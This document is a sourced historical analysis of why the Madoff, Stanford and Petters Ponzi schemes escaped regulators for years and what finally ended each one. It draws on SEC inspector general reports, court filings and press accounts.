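After the collapse, Kotz's office searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people to find out why the SEC had missed the fraud. Its report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009), concluded that the SEC could have uncovered the fraud at any time from June 1992.

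Kotz counted six substantive complaints. The first, in 1992, concerned the "100%" safe investments that led the SEC to Avellino & Bienes. The most detailed came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who sent the SEC versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including impossibly steady returns and more options trading than seemed realistic.

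In May 2003 a hedge fund manager pointed out to the SEC that Madoff's returns had shown no correlation with the stock market for more than ten years. This was strange because Madoff said he made his money by holding a basket of the largest American stocks. In April 2004 SEC examiners came across emails in which employees of another firm discussed their own investment with Madoff. One of them had worked out that the options exchanges did not handle enough volume for Madoff's supposed trades, and that he could not plausibly have found anyone to trade with privately.

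An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million wrote to the SEC in October 2005, weeks before Madoff's account ran low. The sixth complaint, from a "concerned citizen," arrived in December 2006. The same person wrote again in March 2008, adding that Madoff kept two sets of records. The SEC also knew of the two 2001 articles questioning why nobody else could match Madoff's results with the same strategy.

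The agency responded to some of these warnings with three examinations, which are inspections of a firm's records, and two enforcement investigations, which can lead to a lawsuit. One examination and one investigation took place in 1992 and focused on the feeder.

The other two examinations, in 2004 and 2005, overlapped. Two SEC offices ran them without knowing about each other until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. Both teams looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker trades for himself ahead of his customers' orders. One team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokerage industry's own regulator, for independent trading data, but never sent it because reviewing the reply would have taken too long. An assistant director on the other examination wrote to a financial institution that Madoff claimed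 to use to clear his trades. The institution replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. The assistant director assumed that Madoff had traded through a foreign broker, and the examiners did not recall seeing the reply.

The second enforcement investigation, in 2006, followed Markopolos's 2005 complaint, but the staff doubted him almost immediately and turned down his offers of more evidence. They spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date, were told he did not, and did not follow up.

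The staff also questioned Madoff under oath in May 2006, two days after an NASD official told them they "needed to do a little bit more homework," according to the extracts in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized* reported that Madoff attributed his results to a "gut feel" for when the market would rise or fall.

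### The check nobody made

The Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central depository for US securities, holds shares on behalf of brokers and records who owns them. Madoff's firm used DTC for its real trades, and its computers compared the firm's records with DTC's. The computer that produced clients' statements was not connected to DTC, because DTC had no record of the shares on those statements.

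An SEC employee who asked DTC directly for the firm's holdings would have seen at once that Madoff held far less than he reported. According to the political blog Daily Kos, Madoff reported that one feeder fund held $2.5 billion of securities when he held $18 million to $24 million, less than 1 percent of that amount. (The blog called the securities index options, though the figures seem to refer to shares.) SEC staff looked at DTC records in 1992, but they got them from Madoff.

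According to the U.S. Department of Justice, when the SEC examined Madoff's firm in 2004, he tried to make it appear that other institutions held his clients' shares. That would explain why the Depository Trust Company's records showed none under his firm's name. His programmers relabeled accounts so that "ABC Fund" became a bank acting for the benefit of ABC Fund. They also produced records for fewer than 20 clients, which hid thousands of others.

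A European accounting firm, by contrast, expected Madoff to be holding the shares himself. For visitors like these, his staff forged DTC reports, matching the layout, typeface and paper of real ones. He told American regulators that he traded with European banks and told European auditors that he traded with American dealers, so that neither could easily check. He also prepared for requests to watch him trade. One employee would enter orders on a screen while another sat at a linked computer in a nearby office, pretending to be a trader in Europe.

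These deceptions worked on people who got their evidence from Madoff, but they could not have changed a report that DTC sent straight to the SEC. According to Daily Maverick's *Bernie Madoff to SEC* (2009), Madoff said in a prison interview that the first step in uncovering a Ponzi scheme is to check with the central clearinghouse.

Madoff came close to being caught in 2006. During his testimony on Friday, May 19, he gave the SEC his DTC account number and assumed that someone would call on Monday. "I thought it was the end game, over," he told Kotz's office, but nobody called. The firm was also near default that week, and its debt on its credit line peaked on Thursday, May 25. By June 6 new deposits had repaid the emergency loans, and the scheme lasted another two and a half years.

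Kotz's conclusion seems right, although he had the benefit of hindsight and an inspector general is more likely to find a missed opportunity than to excuse one. The SEC had already received two outside replies that contradicted Madoff's story, and Madoff himself was "astonished" that it did not contact DTC.

The SEC staff were inexperienced and confused about how Madoff's business worked, but Kotz found no evidence of bribery or of interference by senior officials. Many people also "just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme," Kotz told senators (The Washington Times, 2009). From 1997, SEC examiners suspected another large operator, Allen Stanford, of running a Ponzi scheme, but the SEC never examined Madoff for one.

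Several private firms with no power to demand documents examined the trading Madoff described, doubted that it was possible, and kept their money away from him. This protected the firms, but the fraud continued.

The failed inquiries probably helped Madoff raise money. He told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured them. Barlevy and Xavier's model predicts this effect. Investors trusted the examinations too much because they could not have known that nobody had checked the trades.

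The 2006 investigation did force Madoff to register as an investment adviser. In his January 2008 filing, he reported 23 clients and about $17 billion under management, when he had thousands of clients whose statements showed well over $50 billion in total. Registration allowed the SEC to examine him as an adviser, but the SEC had not done so before he confessed.

### The last days

As the money ran out, Madoff and DiPascali discussed who should get the rest. They decided to close the accounts of employees, family and friends and to ignore the requests of large institutions. DiPascali went through the client lists, and staff prepared checks for more than $150 million.

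On December 9 Madoff told a senior employee that he wanted to pay staff bonuses that month, although the firm normally paid them in February. FBI agent Theodore Cacioppi described what followed in the *Complaint* that charged Madoff with fraud. On December 10 two senior employees, Madoff's sons Mark and Andrew, went to his office to ask about the bonuses. He told them he had recently made some profits and that this was a good time to distribute them. When they challenged this explanation, he said he wasn't sure he could "hold it together" at the office and took them to his apartment.

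There he told them that the advisory business was "basically, a giant Ponzi scheme" and had been insolvent for years. He put the losses at $50 billion or more. He planned to surrender in about a week, after paying the remaining $200 million to $300 million to selected employees, relatives and friends.

Madoff's sons reported him. The next morning Cacioppi and another agent came to the apartment and asked whether there was an innocent explanation. "There is no innocent explanation," Madoff answered, and they arrested him. The SEC sued the same day, and its *Complaint* requested an immediate asset freeze and a receiver to keep him from giving the remaining money to people he favored. The authorities seized the checks before anyone could send them.

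Madoff pleaded guilty in March 2009, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison. Prosecutors put his clients' losses at between $13 billion and $65 billion. The range is wide mainly because the higher figure includes fictitious profits.

The last $200 million to $300 million would have covered less than half a cent of each dollar on clients' statements. Clients eventually got back much more, because a court-appointed trustee sued people and funds that had taken money out before the collapse. The estate of one investor, Jeffry Picower, returned $7.2 billion, of which $5 billion went to the trustee. By July 24, 2026, the trustee had recovered about $15.5 billion and distributed about $14.8 billion (Madoff Trustee, 2026).

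### How long he might have lasted

Madoff's cash was growing when the crisis came. The clients' account was nearly empty in the spring of 2006, but two years later his reserve exceeded $5.5 billion, so he was gaining about $2.6 billion a year after paying redemptions. This suggests he would have survived 2009 if markets had stayed calm.

Beyond that, the answer depends on cash flows that are not publicly known in detail. A rough projection starts in the summer of 2008 with $5.5 billion in cash and $64 billion on clients' statements. It assumes that clients are credited 10 percent a year and that deposits stay constant, and it leaves out interest and Madoff's own spending. The table gives the year he would have become unable to pay, for different guesses about withdrawals and deposits.

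| Share of balances withdrawn each year | Cash gained in the first year | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.6 billion | 2019–20 |
| 10% | $2.6 billion | 2015–16 |
| 15% | $2.6 billion | 2014–15 |
| 10% | none | 2012–13 |

On these assumptions he had between four and eleven more years. Growing deposits would have given him longer. The later dates are somewhat doubtful because Madoff was 70 in 2008 and died in prison in 2021. Someone else might have had to take over the fraud, or might have discovered it.

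The projection also assumes no further shocks. In late 2008 clients withdrew or requested about $13 billion. Madoff's cash peaks at just over $10 billion in the second row of the table, so requests on that scale would have ended the scheme in any year. A smaller shock might have been enough, since the shortage of 2005–06 came without a recession or a market crash.

Investigators could have reached Madoff first. If his chance of being detected had been 5 percent a year, he would have had about a 70 percent chance of going undetected for another seven years. Five inquiries in sixteen years had failed to expose him, which suggests that the true yearly chance was no higher than 5 percent. But it was low because of how the SEC conducted those inquiries, and a single employee could have ended the scheme in an afternoon by calling DTC.

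The surge in redemptions after September 2008 triggered the collapse of Madoff's scheme. No known investigation was closing in on him, and without the financial crisis he would very likely have lasted at least another year. The crisis also brought down many other Ponzi schemes around the same time. The shock was fatal because of the hidden shortfall, but the shortfall had existed for decades and does not explain why the scheme collapsed when it did.

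Madoff's confession to his sons on December 10 exposed the scheme. They reported it to the authorities, and the next day he was arrested and the SEC sued him. He had already decided to give himself up, but his sons' questions about the bonuses brought the end forward by about a week, before he could send the checks to his friends and family.

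## Stanford: suspected in 1997, sued in 2009

SEC examiners in Fort Worth, Texas, concluded in 1997 that Allen Stanford was probably running a Ponzi scheme. They came to much the same conclusion in 1998, 2002 and 2004. The SEC did not sue him until February 2009, two months after Madoff's arrest. By then Stanford's bank owed its depositors about $7.2 billion.

### Certificates of deposit from Antigua

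Stanford owned more than 130 companies, two of which were central to the scheme. Stanford International Bank took in the money. According to a Department of Justice indictment (2009), the bank began in Montserrat under another name in about 1985 and moved to Antigua, another Caribbean island, about four years later. Stanford Group Company, a brokerage firm in Houston, registered with the SEC in 1995 and found many of the bank's customers.

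The bank sold little except certificates of deposit (CDs), which are deposits that customers agree to leave in place for a set time at a set rate of interest. The US government insures CDs from American banks up to a limit, but it did not insure Stanford's. His bank lent only to its own depositors, so it had to earn the interest it owed by investing.

In 1997 Stanford's bank paid 7.25 percent a year on a one-month deposit and 10 percent on a three-year one, when American banks paid about 5.8 percent. It also paid the Houston brokerage 3.75 percent of each referred customer's balance a year. It therefore had to earn between 11 and 13.75 percent to cover interest and fees, yet it promised in its brochures to hold safe investments that it could sell quickly.

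The gap was widest in 2002. In her *Declaration of Karyl Van Tassel* (2010), a forensic accountant working for the bank's court-appointed receiver noted that the bank paid 7.17 percent that year, nearly four times the American average of 1.85 percent. The bank claimed to have earned 14 percent on its portfolio that year, while the S&P 500 fell by 23 percent. The SEC pointed out in its complaint that the bank had reported a return of exactly 15.71 percent in both 1995 and 1996. A consultant hired by Stanford's brokerage called that "impossible" for a diversified portfolio.

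The brokers had financial reasons not to ask about this. By the 2000s the brokerage received 3 percent a year for as long as a customer held a CD, or 15 percent over five years, compared with a one-time fee of at most 0.125 percent for a typical American bank's CD. Individual advisers could earn up to 1 percent a year on their clients' balances, so they lost income whenever a client redeemed. The fees were expensive for the bank, but they also discouraged redemptions it could not afford.

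James Davis, the bank's finance chief and Stanford's college roommate, later pleaded guilty and admitted that the bank could pay redemptions only with new investors' money. He and his colleagues chose the revenue they wanted to report and worked backward to the investments that would have produced it. At the end of 2008 the bank claimed $8.3 billion of financial assets. Van Tassel found less than $500 million of securities. Another $1.8 billion was loans to Stanford himself. The bank valued undeveloped land in Antigua at $3.2 billion, though his companies had bought it that year for $63.5 million.

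Van Tassel was not a neutral witness, since the receiver used her declaration to support a freeze on the accounts of former Stanford employees. But Davis's guilty plea supports her main finding, and the dispute over the value of the land or the private companies matters little because the shortfall exceeds $6 billion.

Until 2008 the scheme had plenty of new money. Stanford International Bank reported deposits of $3.8 billion at the end of 2005, $5.0 billion a year later and $6.7 billion at the end of 2007. If interest added about 7 percent a year, new deposits must have exceeded withdrawals by roughly $1 billion in 2006 and $1.3 billion in 2007. The deposit totals are the bank's own figures, but it had less reason to exaggerate deposits, which were debts to its customers, than its assets.

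### Four examinations

When the SEC's examiners suspect fraud, they refer the case to the enforcement staff, who decide whether to investigate and sue. The table traces the four Stanford examinations from the examiners to the enforcement staff, based on the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of the SEC's Response to Concerns Regarding Robert Allen Stanford's Alleged Ponzi Scheme* (2010). The amounts are estimates of how much the Houston brokerage's customers held in CDs.

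| Year | CDs held | Examiners' conclusion | Enforcement's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $307 million | "Possible Ponzi scheme" | Opened an inquiry eight months later and closed it after three |
| 1998 | Up to $250 million | CD sales probably fraudulent | Probably never read the report |
| 2002 | $640 million | Highest possible risk rating, partly on suspicion of a Ponzi scheme | Declined to open a case |
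| 2004 | $1.5 billion | "Very large Ponzi scheme" | Refused in March 2005, then opened an inquiry under new leadership |

The first examination took six days of fieldwork. Julie Preuitt, who supervised it, had noticed that the brokerage's revenue had grown from very little to an enormous amount within two years. The examiner found that Stanford had put $19 million of cash into the firm in 1996. The bank had lent almost the same amount, $19.03 million, to him and another of his companies. The firm's lawyer said the cash was Stanford's own, but Preuitt thought he might be stealing from investors. When her supervisor retired that year, he told her to keep an eye on Stanford because "some day it's going to blow up."

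Enforcement lawyers opened their 1998 inquiry only after the US Customs Department raised concerns about money laundering. They asked the brokerage for documents, it refused to produce many of them, and they took no further steps. Hugh Wright, who ran enforcement in Fort Worth until that June, later testified that "we all thought it was a Ponzi scheme to start with." He said they could do nothing without subpoena power and did not have enough facts to ask the SEC's commissioners for it. The lawyers needed Stanford's records to gather those facts.

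Meanwhile, a second team was examining the brokerage as an investment adviser. An adviser must have a reasonable basis for what it recommends, but the brokerage had "virtually nothing" on how the bank invested its customers' money. The examiners wrote to the firm in July that this might amount to fraud on its clients. The enforcement staff closed their own inquiry three weeks later.

In 2002 the firm still could not explain how the bank earned its returns. When examiners objected, it said that its executives regularly visited Antigua and received quarterly reports on the portfolio. The examiners wondered why nobody had mentioned the reports before and considered making an unannounced visit to see them, but never did. That December the SEC received a letter from the daughter of an elderly investor, who had much the same doubts as the examiners. The staff decided to forward her letter to the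 Texas securities regulator but never sent it, and nobody replied to her.

Two more warnings arrived in 2003, one from an anonymous insider who described a "massive Ponzi scheme." An enforcement official later explained that his colleagues had preferred to "wait and see if something else would come up." The examiners began their fourth examination in 2004 solely to refer the case again. At a meeting in March 2005, the heads of the Fort Worth office and its enforcement group told the examiner presenting the case that they were not interested. She and her colleagues waited until the enforcement chief left in April and then sent the referral.

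According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Fort Worth Regional Office's Conduct of the Stanford Investigation* (2009), the new inquiry began with a questionnaire to 140 investors. The replies generally confirmed that investors were getting their promised payments, but prompt payment was almost no evidence of honesty.

The staff next asked the bank for documents, six days after its lawyer had made clear that it would not provide any. One official had argued in an email that if they closed the case without asking and Stanford later collapsed, they would "look like fools." The staff were still about to close the case in the autumn, but the examiners protested, and in November the new head of enforcement overruled her staff. The SEC's commissioners approved a formal investigation in October 2006, more than nine years after the first referral.

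The questionnaire alarmed some investors. A former adviser said his phone "lit up like a Christmas tree" on the morning it went out. Many kept investing, however, because their advisers told them the SEC had examined the firm and given it "a clean bill of health." The examinations had concluded the opposite. Madoff had reassured clients in the same way, but his examiners had failed to see the fraud.

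### Why enforcement lawyers kept declining

The lawyers gave two reasons in 1998: few of the known investors were American, and the records were in Antigua. Both had a factual basis. Even in October 2004, US investors held only $227 million of the $1.5 billion in CDs owned by the brokerage's customers. Preuitt thought the investors' nationality was irrelevant, since an American firm was committing the fraud.

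After 2005 the bank cited Antiguan secrecy laws and handed over nothing about its CDs. When the SEC asked Antigua's financial regulator for help, the regulator's head, Leroy King, replied that his agency would have detected any Ponzi scheme. Prosecutors later alleged that Stanford was paying King thousands of dollars in cash to pass on the SEC's requests and send back false answers. But the enforcement staff could not have known in 1998 how hard the records would be to get. The former enforcement chief recalled asking the SEC's international office about Antiguan documents and hearing that they would be "almost impossible" to obtain, but the office had no record of any contact about Stanford before December 2004.

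The SEC Office of Inspector General also blamed the way the agency judged its regional offices. Senior officials in Fort Worth believed that Washington counted the cases they brought, and they encouraged "quick hits" over long investigations with uncertain results. A complicated offshore case could take as long as several easy ones. Ponzi cases were also at a disadvantage because headquarters wanted more accounting fraud cases against large companies. After Fort Worth brought several Ponzi cases in 2000, a senior official in Washington asked the enforcement chief, "What are you bringing these cases for?"

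That enforcement chief took part in most of the decisions not to investigate Stanford. After leaving the SEC, he tried three times to represent Stanford, and did so briefly in 2006 before the agency's ethics office told him it was improper. The inspector general found no evidence that any improper relationship had influenced the staff's reluctance to investigate. The testimony about case counts is fairly convincing because it came from several people with different interests, including the examiners and the officials they blamed.

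The SEC could also have sued the brokerage without proving a Ponzi scheme or obtaining any records from Antigua. Examiners had documented in 1998 and 2002 that the firm was recommending CDs it knew almost nothing about, a possible breach of an investment adviser's duty to its clients. Enforcement staff never considered such a suit in 2005, partly because their new chief did not know that the firm was an investment adviser, which she learned only while testifying to the inspector general in January 2010.

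Such a suit might well have ended the scheme. In 2002 the brokerage's customers held about $640 million of the bank's $1.1 billion in CDs. If new sales were split in roughly the same way, stopping the brokerage from selling CDs would have cut off more than half of the bank's new money. An allegation of fraud would also have encouraged existing customers to redeem. The inspector general cited a survey in which 95 percent of 211 Stanford investors said that an SEC inquiry would have affected their decision to invest. But people who have lost their savings are likely to say so, and the many who kept buying after the 2005 questionnaire are better evidence of how investors behave. Still, a salesman would have found a public lawsuit much harder to explain away.

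The inspector general's 2009 report did not find that the SEC had neglected its duty. *Probe of Stanford quashed for 12 years* (2010), an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, noted the sharp contrast with the second report. The two reports mostly cover different years, since the first dealt with the investigation that began in 2005 and the second with what the SEC did before 2006.

### The last year

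In April 2008, almost three years into the investigation, a whistleblower wrote to the SEC that the CDs were "a complete fraud" but admitted having no proof. The staff referred their suspicions to the Justice Department the same month. Prosecutors asked them to take no further steps on the bank or its CDs while the department considered its own investigation. By July the SEC had stopped investigating the brokerage's sales practices too.

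Other insiders had spoken up earlier. One adviser fired in 2002 alleged a Ponzi scheme in an arbitration case. Two others, Charles Rawl and Mark Tidwell, left in 2007 and said the firm had forced them out for refusing to take part in illegal marketing. None of them gave the authorities an account from inside the fraud, as an accomplice of Thomas Petters, who ran another large Ponzi scheme, did in 2008.

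That July, Bloomberg reported that the SEC was investigating the CD sales and had subpoenaed Rawl and Tidwell. Several investors withdrew money. One adviser told a colleague that he had lost more of the bank's deposits because of the article. The SEC's investigation therefore caused some redemptions even while it was stalled, though how many is unclear.

The financial crisis then did far more damage. Van Tassel found that every month from October 2008 on, new money did not cover payments to existing investors. Between January 2008 and mid-February 2009, the bank paid out about $2 billion in principal and interest. Its debt to depositors rose by about $500 million over roughly the same period, which is about what it would have credited in interest. New sales must therefore have also been around $2 billion. A year earlier, customers had put in $1.3 billion more than they took out. That surplus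 was now gone, and the bank still had to pay for commissions, salaries, and Stanford's jets and yacht.

Allen Stanford wrote in a 2008 issue of Stanford Financial Group's magazine for clients and staff that the company's liquidity was "stronger today than at any time in our 76-year history." By then the bank was losing its ability to pay. In late November it offered 5.4 percent on a three-year CD, while comparable American banks offered less than 3.2 percent. By February it was quoting more than 10 percent on five-year CDs. Interest rates elsewhere were falling, and a healthy bank would hardly have needed to offer so much.

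By mid-December the bank had also decided to sell about $250 million of its investments, more than 30 percent of the portfolio run by outside managers. An analyst asked why it was not selling from the much larger portfolio that only Stanford and Davis controlled instead. The chief investment officer, Laura Pendergest-Holt, answered that the larger portfolio was mainly in real estate and private companies, which are hard to sell. The bank had told depositors that it kept their money in "highly marketable securities."

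Outsiders had already asked similar questions. In early 2007 Billy Hall, a prospective customer, sent his adviser an analysis in which he argued that a small fall in share prices could leave the bank relying on new deposits to repay old ones. In 2008 an accountant advising another prospective customer asked how he could know that the bank's steady results were real. The brokerage circulated both messages internally and continued selling.

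Pershing, which handled payments for the brokerage, had been asking for an independent report on the bank's finances since the spring of 2008. On November 28 the brokerage's president replied that getting one was "not a priority." On December 12, the day after Madoff's arrest, Pershing said it would no longer send customers' money to the bank. The timing suggests that Madoff's exposure made it less willing to wait. Since 2006 Pershing had sent the bank about $517 million, an average of $15 million a month. If the bank was selling about $150 million of CDs a month in 2008, Pershing's decision cut off perhaps a tenth of its new money.

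The bank tried to calm its customers by falsely announcing that it had no direct or indirect exposure to Madoff. One of its analysts had estimated an indirect loss of $400,000, a trivial amount for a bank that claimed to hold $8 billion.

Madoff's exposure also revived the SEC's case. The Fort Worth staff contacted the FBI and learned that its investigation of Stanford was still preliminary. The FBI asked the staff to keep waiting, so they appealed to the Justice Department, which withdrew its objection because of the recent Madoff revelations. In January 2009 a former Stanford employee gave the SEC important documents and sworn testimony.

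By this time some large investors were getting out. Citing the receiver's lawsuit to recover the money, Cohn (2011) reported that two Libyan state funds had withdrawn nearly $55 million in total, including $12 million in January. In early February the bank failed to provide $28 million it had promised to a Florida communications company. The following week one customer asked to redeem a multimillion-dollar CD and was falsely told that the SEC had frozen the account for two months. Another was told that Stanford had ordered a two-month halt to redemptions.

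The SEC sued on February 16, after learning that the bank had tried to move more than $178 million out of its accounts in the previous two weeks. The complaint accused Stanford of misleading investors about the safety of their money, but it did not allege a Ponzi scheme because the staff still had no proof of one. A judge froze the assets and appointed a receiver, who obtained the bank's records and shared them with the SEC. The records proved what the agency's examiners had suspected since 1997, and the SEC added the Ponzi allegation on February 27.

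### Did the SEC end the scheme or bury it?

The SEC arguably ended Stanford's scheme. The bank was still selling CDs on the day of the suit. Its customers were less able than Madoff's to start a run, because many had agreed to leave their money in for months or years. Stanford could also refuse early redemptions, blame the SEC and hope that markets recovered. He showed no sign of confessing, and he and Davis refused to testify.

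But he was very short of money. If the bank raised its $250 million from investments between October and mid-December, it was using up about $100 million a month. At that rate, the securities left at the end of December, worth less than $500 million, would have lasted less than five months. If the $178 million in February was meant for redemptions, the bank was by then spending several times faster and might have run out in March. Even if every Stanford company had sold everything it owned at market value, the proceeds would have been under $1 billion, enough for about ten months at the slower rate.

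Settling the question more firmly would require knowing the cash in the bank's accounts on February 16, the redemptions due over the next few months, and the monthly sales of new CDs, but none of these figures is well established. The SEC's complaint put the bank's cash and similar holdings at about $800 million in December, which is hard to reconcile with Van Tassel's total of under $1 billion for all the Stanford companies' assets two months later. She reported that more money was leaving than arriving each month from October, but not how much more. It is also unclear how much customers had asked for and not received, since the only evidence is a few individual cases. A rise in sales could have given Stanford more time, though he was already offering double the usual interest and had not found enough buyers.

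The second interpretation therefore seems considerably more likely. The SEC sued a bank that had started refusing to pay its customers and would probably have failed within months. The suit still stopped the sale of worthless CDs and kept Stanford from deciding who got the remaining money, but it came too late to prevent most of the losses.

The financial crisis also helped bring about the suit. Redemptions forced Madoff to confess, his confession persuaded prosecutors to let the SEC proceed against Stanford, and the SEC sued two months later. Without the crisis, the SEC might have kept waiting for the Justice Department, and Stanford would probably have kept attracting more money than he paid out. This is less certain than it was for Madoff, because by 2008 the SEC had a formal investigation of Stanford open and had made a criminal referral. Prosecutors might have acted against him within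 a few years anyway.

A cash shortage that began in October 2008 triggered the collapse, and publicity about the SEC's investigation contributed to a lesser extent. The press had already reported on the investigation, but the SEC's lawsuit made the fraud widely known, even though the word "Ponzi" did not yet appear in it. The scheme legally ended the same day, when the court froze the assets and appointed a receiver. A jury convicted Stanford in 2012, and a judge sentenced him to 110 years in prison. In August 2025, more than sixteen years after the freeze, the receiver asked the court for permission to begin winding up his work, according to the Stanford Financial Group Examiner.

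## Petters: an accomplice goes to the authorities in 2008

Thomas Petters's scheme collapsed in September 2008, less than three months before Madoff's. On September 8, Deanna Coleman, who had forged documents for Petters for more than a decade, confessed to federal authorities in Minneapolis. No regulator or newspaper had exposed the scheme. Of the large schemes that failed around that time, it is the one that most plausibly ended because of a confession rather than a shortage of money.

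### Lending against imaginary televisions

Petters was a Minnesota businessman who owned Polaroid, Sun Country Airlines and the catalog retailer Fingerhut. He bought them with money from another of his companies, Petters Company Inc. (PCI), which claimed to trade in surplus consumer electronics. PCI told investors it had to pay for the goods up front, while big retailers paid only on delivery. So it borrowed the purchase price, usually for up to 180 days and at 11 percent a year or more, and gave the lender a claim on the goods.

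One loan in April 2008 was secured by 2,800 projectors, which PCI was supposedly buying for $5.26 million and reselling to the warehouse chain Sam's Club for $5.84 million. The projectors did not exist, and Coleman and Robert White, PCI's chief financial officer, forged the purchase orders. Two other associates, Larry Reynolds and Michael Catain, posed as suppliers, took in investors' money and passed it to PCI for a small commission. Catain ran his company from an office above his car wash. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tom Petters sentenced to 50 years in federal prison* (2010), about $35 billion flowed into one PCI account between 2003 and September 2008, and none of it came from a retailer. The total is far larger than the eventual losses because the same money circulated many times.

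Much of the money came from feeder funds. Gregory Bell's Lancelot hedge funds, near Chicago, raised about $2.62 billion and put almost all of it into PCI's notes. Bell told his investors that retailers would pay into an account he controlled. According to the SEC, he learned in 2004 that PCI itself was making the payments, but he kept telling investors the same thing.

Madoff's clients could leave their money with him for decades, but each of PCI's notes had a repayment date. If PCI owed $3.5 billion on 180-day notes, about $19 million came due on an average day. A lender who lost confidence could decline to lend again when his note came due, without having to ask for a redemption.

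A few outsiders did check. One investment firm looked up a warehouse address on Google Earth and found a vacant lot, according to Minnesota Monthly's *Trust Me*. Like the firms that avoided Madoff, it declined to invest and did not report what it found.

### Sixteen days of recordings

Coleman first called a defense lawyer, Allan Caplan, on a Friday in August 2008. By Caplan's account in the Star Tribune's *Bringing down Twin Cities businessman Tom Petters* (2011), he warned her that she might spend the rest of her life in prison, then told prosecutors he could deliver a $3 billion fraud "on a silver platter" if they agreed to a deal first. He and the prosecutors settled on a single conspiracy charge with a maximum sentence of five years.

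She confessed on September 8 and gave the authorities a list of investors to whom PCI owed more than $3.5 billion. The prosecutor Joe Dixon told the Star Tribune that the government had known nothing about the scheme until then. She went back to work the same day wearing two recorders, one of which looked like a car key, and sat with Petters through a sales pitch to a New York investment firm. Afterwards he told her that the visitors did not know the purchase orders were fake, and that only "divine intervention" could explain how they had gotten away with it for so long.

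In *Application and Affidavit for Search Warrant*, FBI agent Timothy Bisswurm (2008) reported that agents showed four forged purchase orders to a security official at Wal-Mart, which owns Sam's Club. The official said the order numbers were invalid and PCI's vendor number was fictitious. A suspicious lender might have learned this by calling the retailer, and in mid-September Petters asked one lender not to call.

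On September 24 about 150 agents searched Petters's home, his headquarters and other sites. A week later he talked to White about fleeing the country, while an FBI agent stood at White's side. Agents arrested Petters on October 3, and a court froze his assets three days later.

At trial, Petters did not dispute that a fraud had occurred. In *United States v. Thomas Petter*, Judge Bobby Shepherd (2011) summarized Petters's defense as a claim that he had not known the fraud's extent and was not responsible for it. The jury convicted him on all twenty counts, and he received 50 years in prison. Coleman received a year and a day.

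Prosecutors described the fraud as a $3.7 billion scheme, and the SEC calculated that investors held $3.5 billion of worthless notes. Both figures seem to be based on what PCI owed, which would include promised interest, so investors probably lost somewhat less cash.

### A year of late payments

By the time Coleman called a lawyer, PCI had been short of cash for about a year. In its complaint against Petters and Bell, the SEC dated the shortage to mid-2007, but in a later complaint about other feeder funds it gave the end of that year. The earlier date fits Lancelot better, because some of the debts that PCI pretended to repay in April 2008 had been due since June and July 2007.

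On December 18, 2007, Bell extended the term of every PCI note that Lancelot held from 180 to 270 days. The extension put overdue notes back on schedule, though PCI had paid nothing. In his *Plea Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2010), Bell admitted that he told investors about the extension only if they asked and did not tell them the reason for it.

Despite the extra time, PCI was behind again by February 2008, by more than $130 million, and Bell and Petters began sending money back and forth between Lancelot and PCI. At 12:55 p.m. on April 7, Lancelot wired PCI $20.2 million, supposedly to buy a new note. By 2:18 p.m. PCI had wired back $20.29 million, supposedly to repay old ones. PCI's debt was almost unchanged, but Lancelot's records made PCI appear to be repaying its notes. The two men arranged at least 56 of these round trips by June, worth $1.22 billion, and about 86 by late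 September. From May they sometimes held back part of the return payment for a day or so, apparently so that the two amounts would not match.

The Palm Beach funds, another group of feeders, did much the same thing with hardly any cash. According to an SEC complaint (2010), on February 20, 2008, the funds swapped 17 PCI notes that were days from default, plus $24,469, for 19 new notes with a face value of $76.2 million. The funds made at least 37 such swaps by September, covering more than $1 billion of notes, and kept reporting steady monthly gains.

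Under these arrangements, PCI's biggest lenders stopped competing for its cash. Lancelot alone held about $1.5 billion of notes, more than two-fifths of the total. But the feeders' own investors could still redeem. According to the Star Tribune, Reynolds testified that Bell told him in early 2008 that he needed $50 million, and later $100 million, to cover redemptions, and that he was "deathly afraid" of the SEC looking at his funds.

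By then Petters was promising some lenders interest of up to 361 percent, Minnesota Monthly reported. In April a Minneapolis hedge fund, Interlachen, lent him $60 million for televisions, and Coleman testified that he used it to pay other investors. The Star Tribune's *Petters trial* (2011) quotes her as saying of that spring and summer, "We didn't have any new money coming in." There was some, given Interlachen's loan and the $243 million that Lancelot raised from its own investors between January and August, but it was not nearly enough.

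Lenders were also asking harder questions. In early September, one of Lancelot's investors asked for a note-by-note account of what PCI had repaid, and a Swiss hedge fund wanted to audit PCI's books and see proof that the merchandise existed. Petters asked, "What are we going to give them? Empty hands?" on September 9, as a hedge fund's auditors were about to arrive.

Petters had been paying late since the 1990s, bouncing checks and blaming slow retailers, so a cash shortage at the time of Coleman's confession would mean little on its own. But the shortage of 2007–08 was much larger. His largest lender had to rewrite every note it held and then supply the money for its own repayments. The shortage also began more than a year before the surge of redemptions that forced Madoff to confess.

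### Why Coleman talked when she did

Coleman testified that she learned of the forgeries within a year of meeting Petters in 1993, according to Twin Cities Business' *Appeals Court Upholds Petters’ Conviction, Sentence*. In an October 2004 letter to Petters, which a forensic accountant found on her computer, she wrote, "Now it's nonstop that I worry about going to prison." It is unclear whether she sent it. She stayed for almost four more years before she confessed, and took $7 million in bonuses in 2006 alone.

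Knowledge and fear were evidently not enough to make her talk. But by the middle of 2008, she testified, she no longer believed Petters's promises to find them a way out, and pressure from investors was building (MPR News' *Petters assistant recalls decision to go to feds* (2009)). According to Caplan, she had realized there would never be enough money to repay everyone.

Coleman was hoping for a light sentence when she testified, so she had reason to present herself well. But "the money was running out" is not an especially flattering motive, and the overdue notes support it. She may also have had personal reasons. She and Petters had been intimate in 2005 and 2006, and she wept in court as she recalled promises he made then. That might explain why she was willing to turn on him, but it explains the timing less well.

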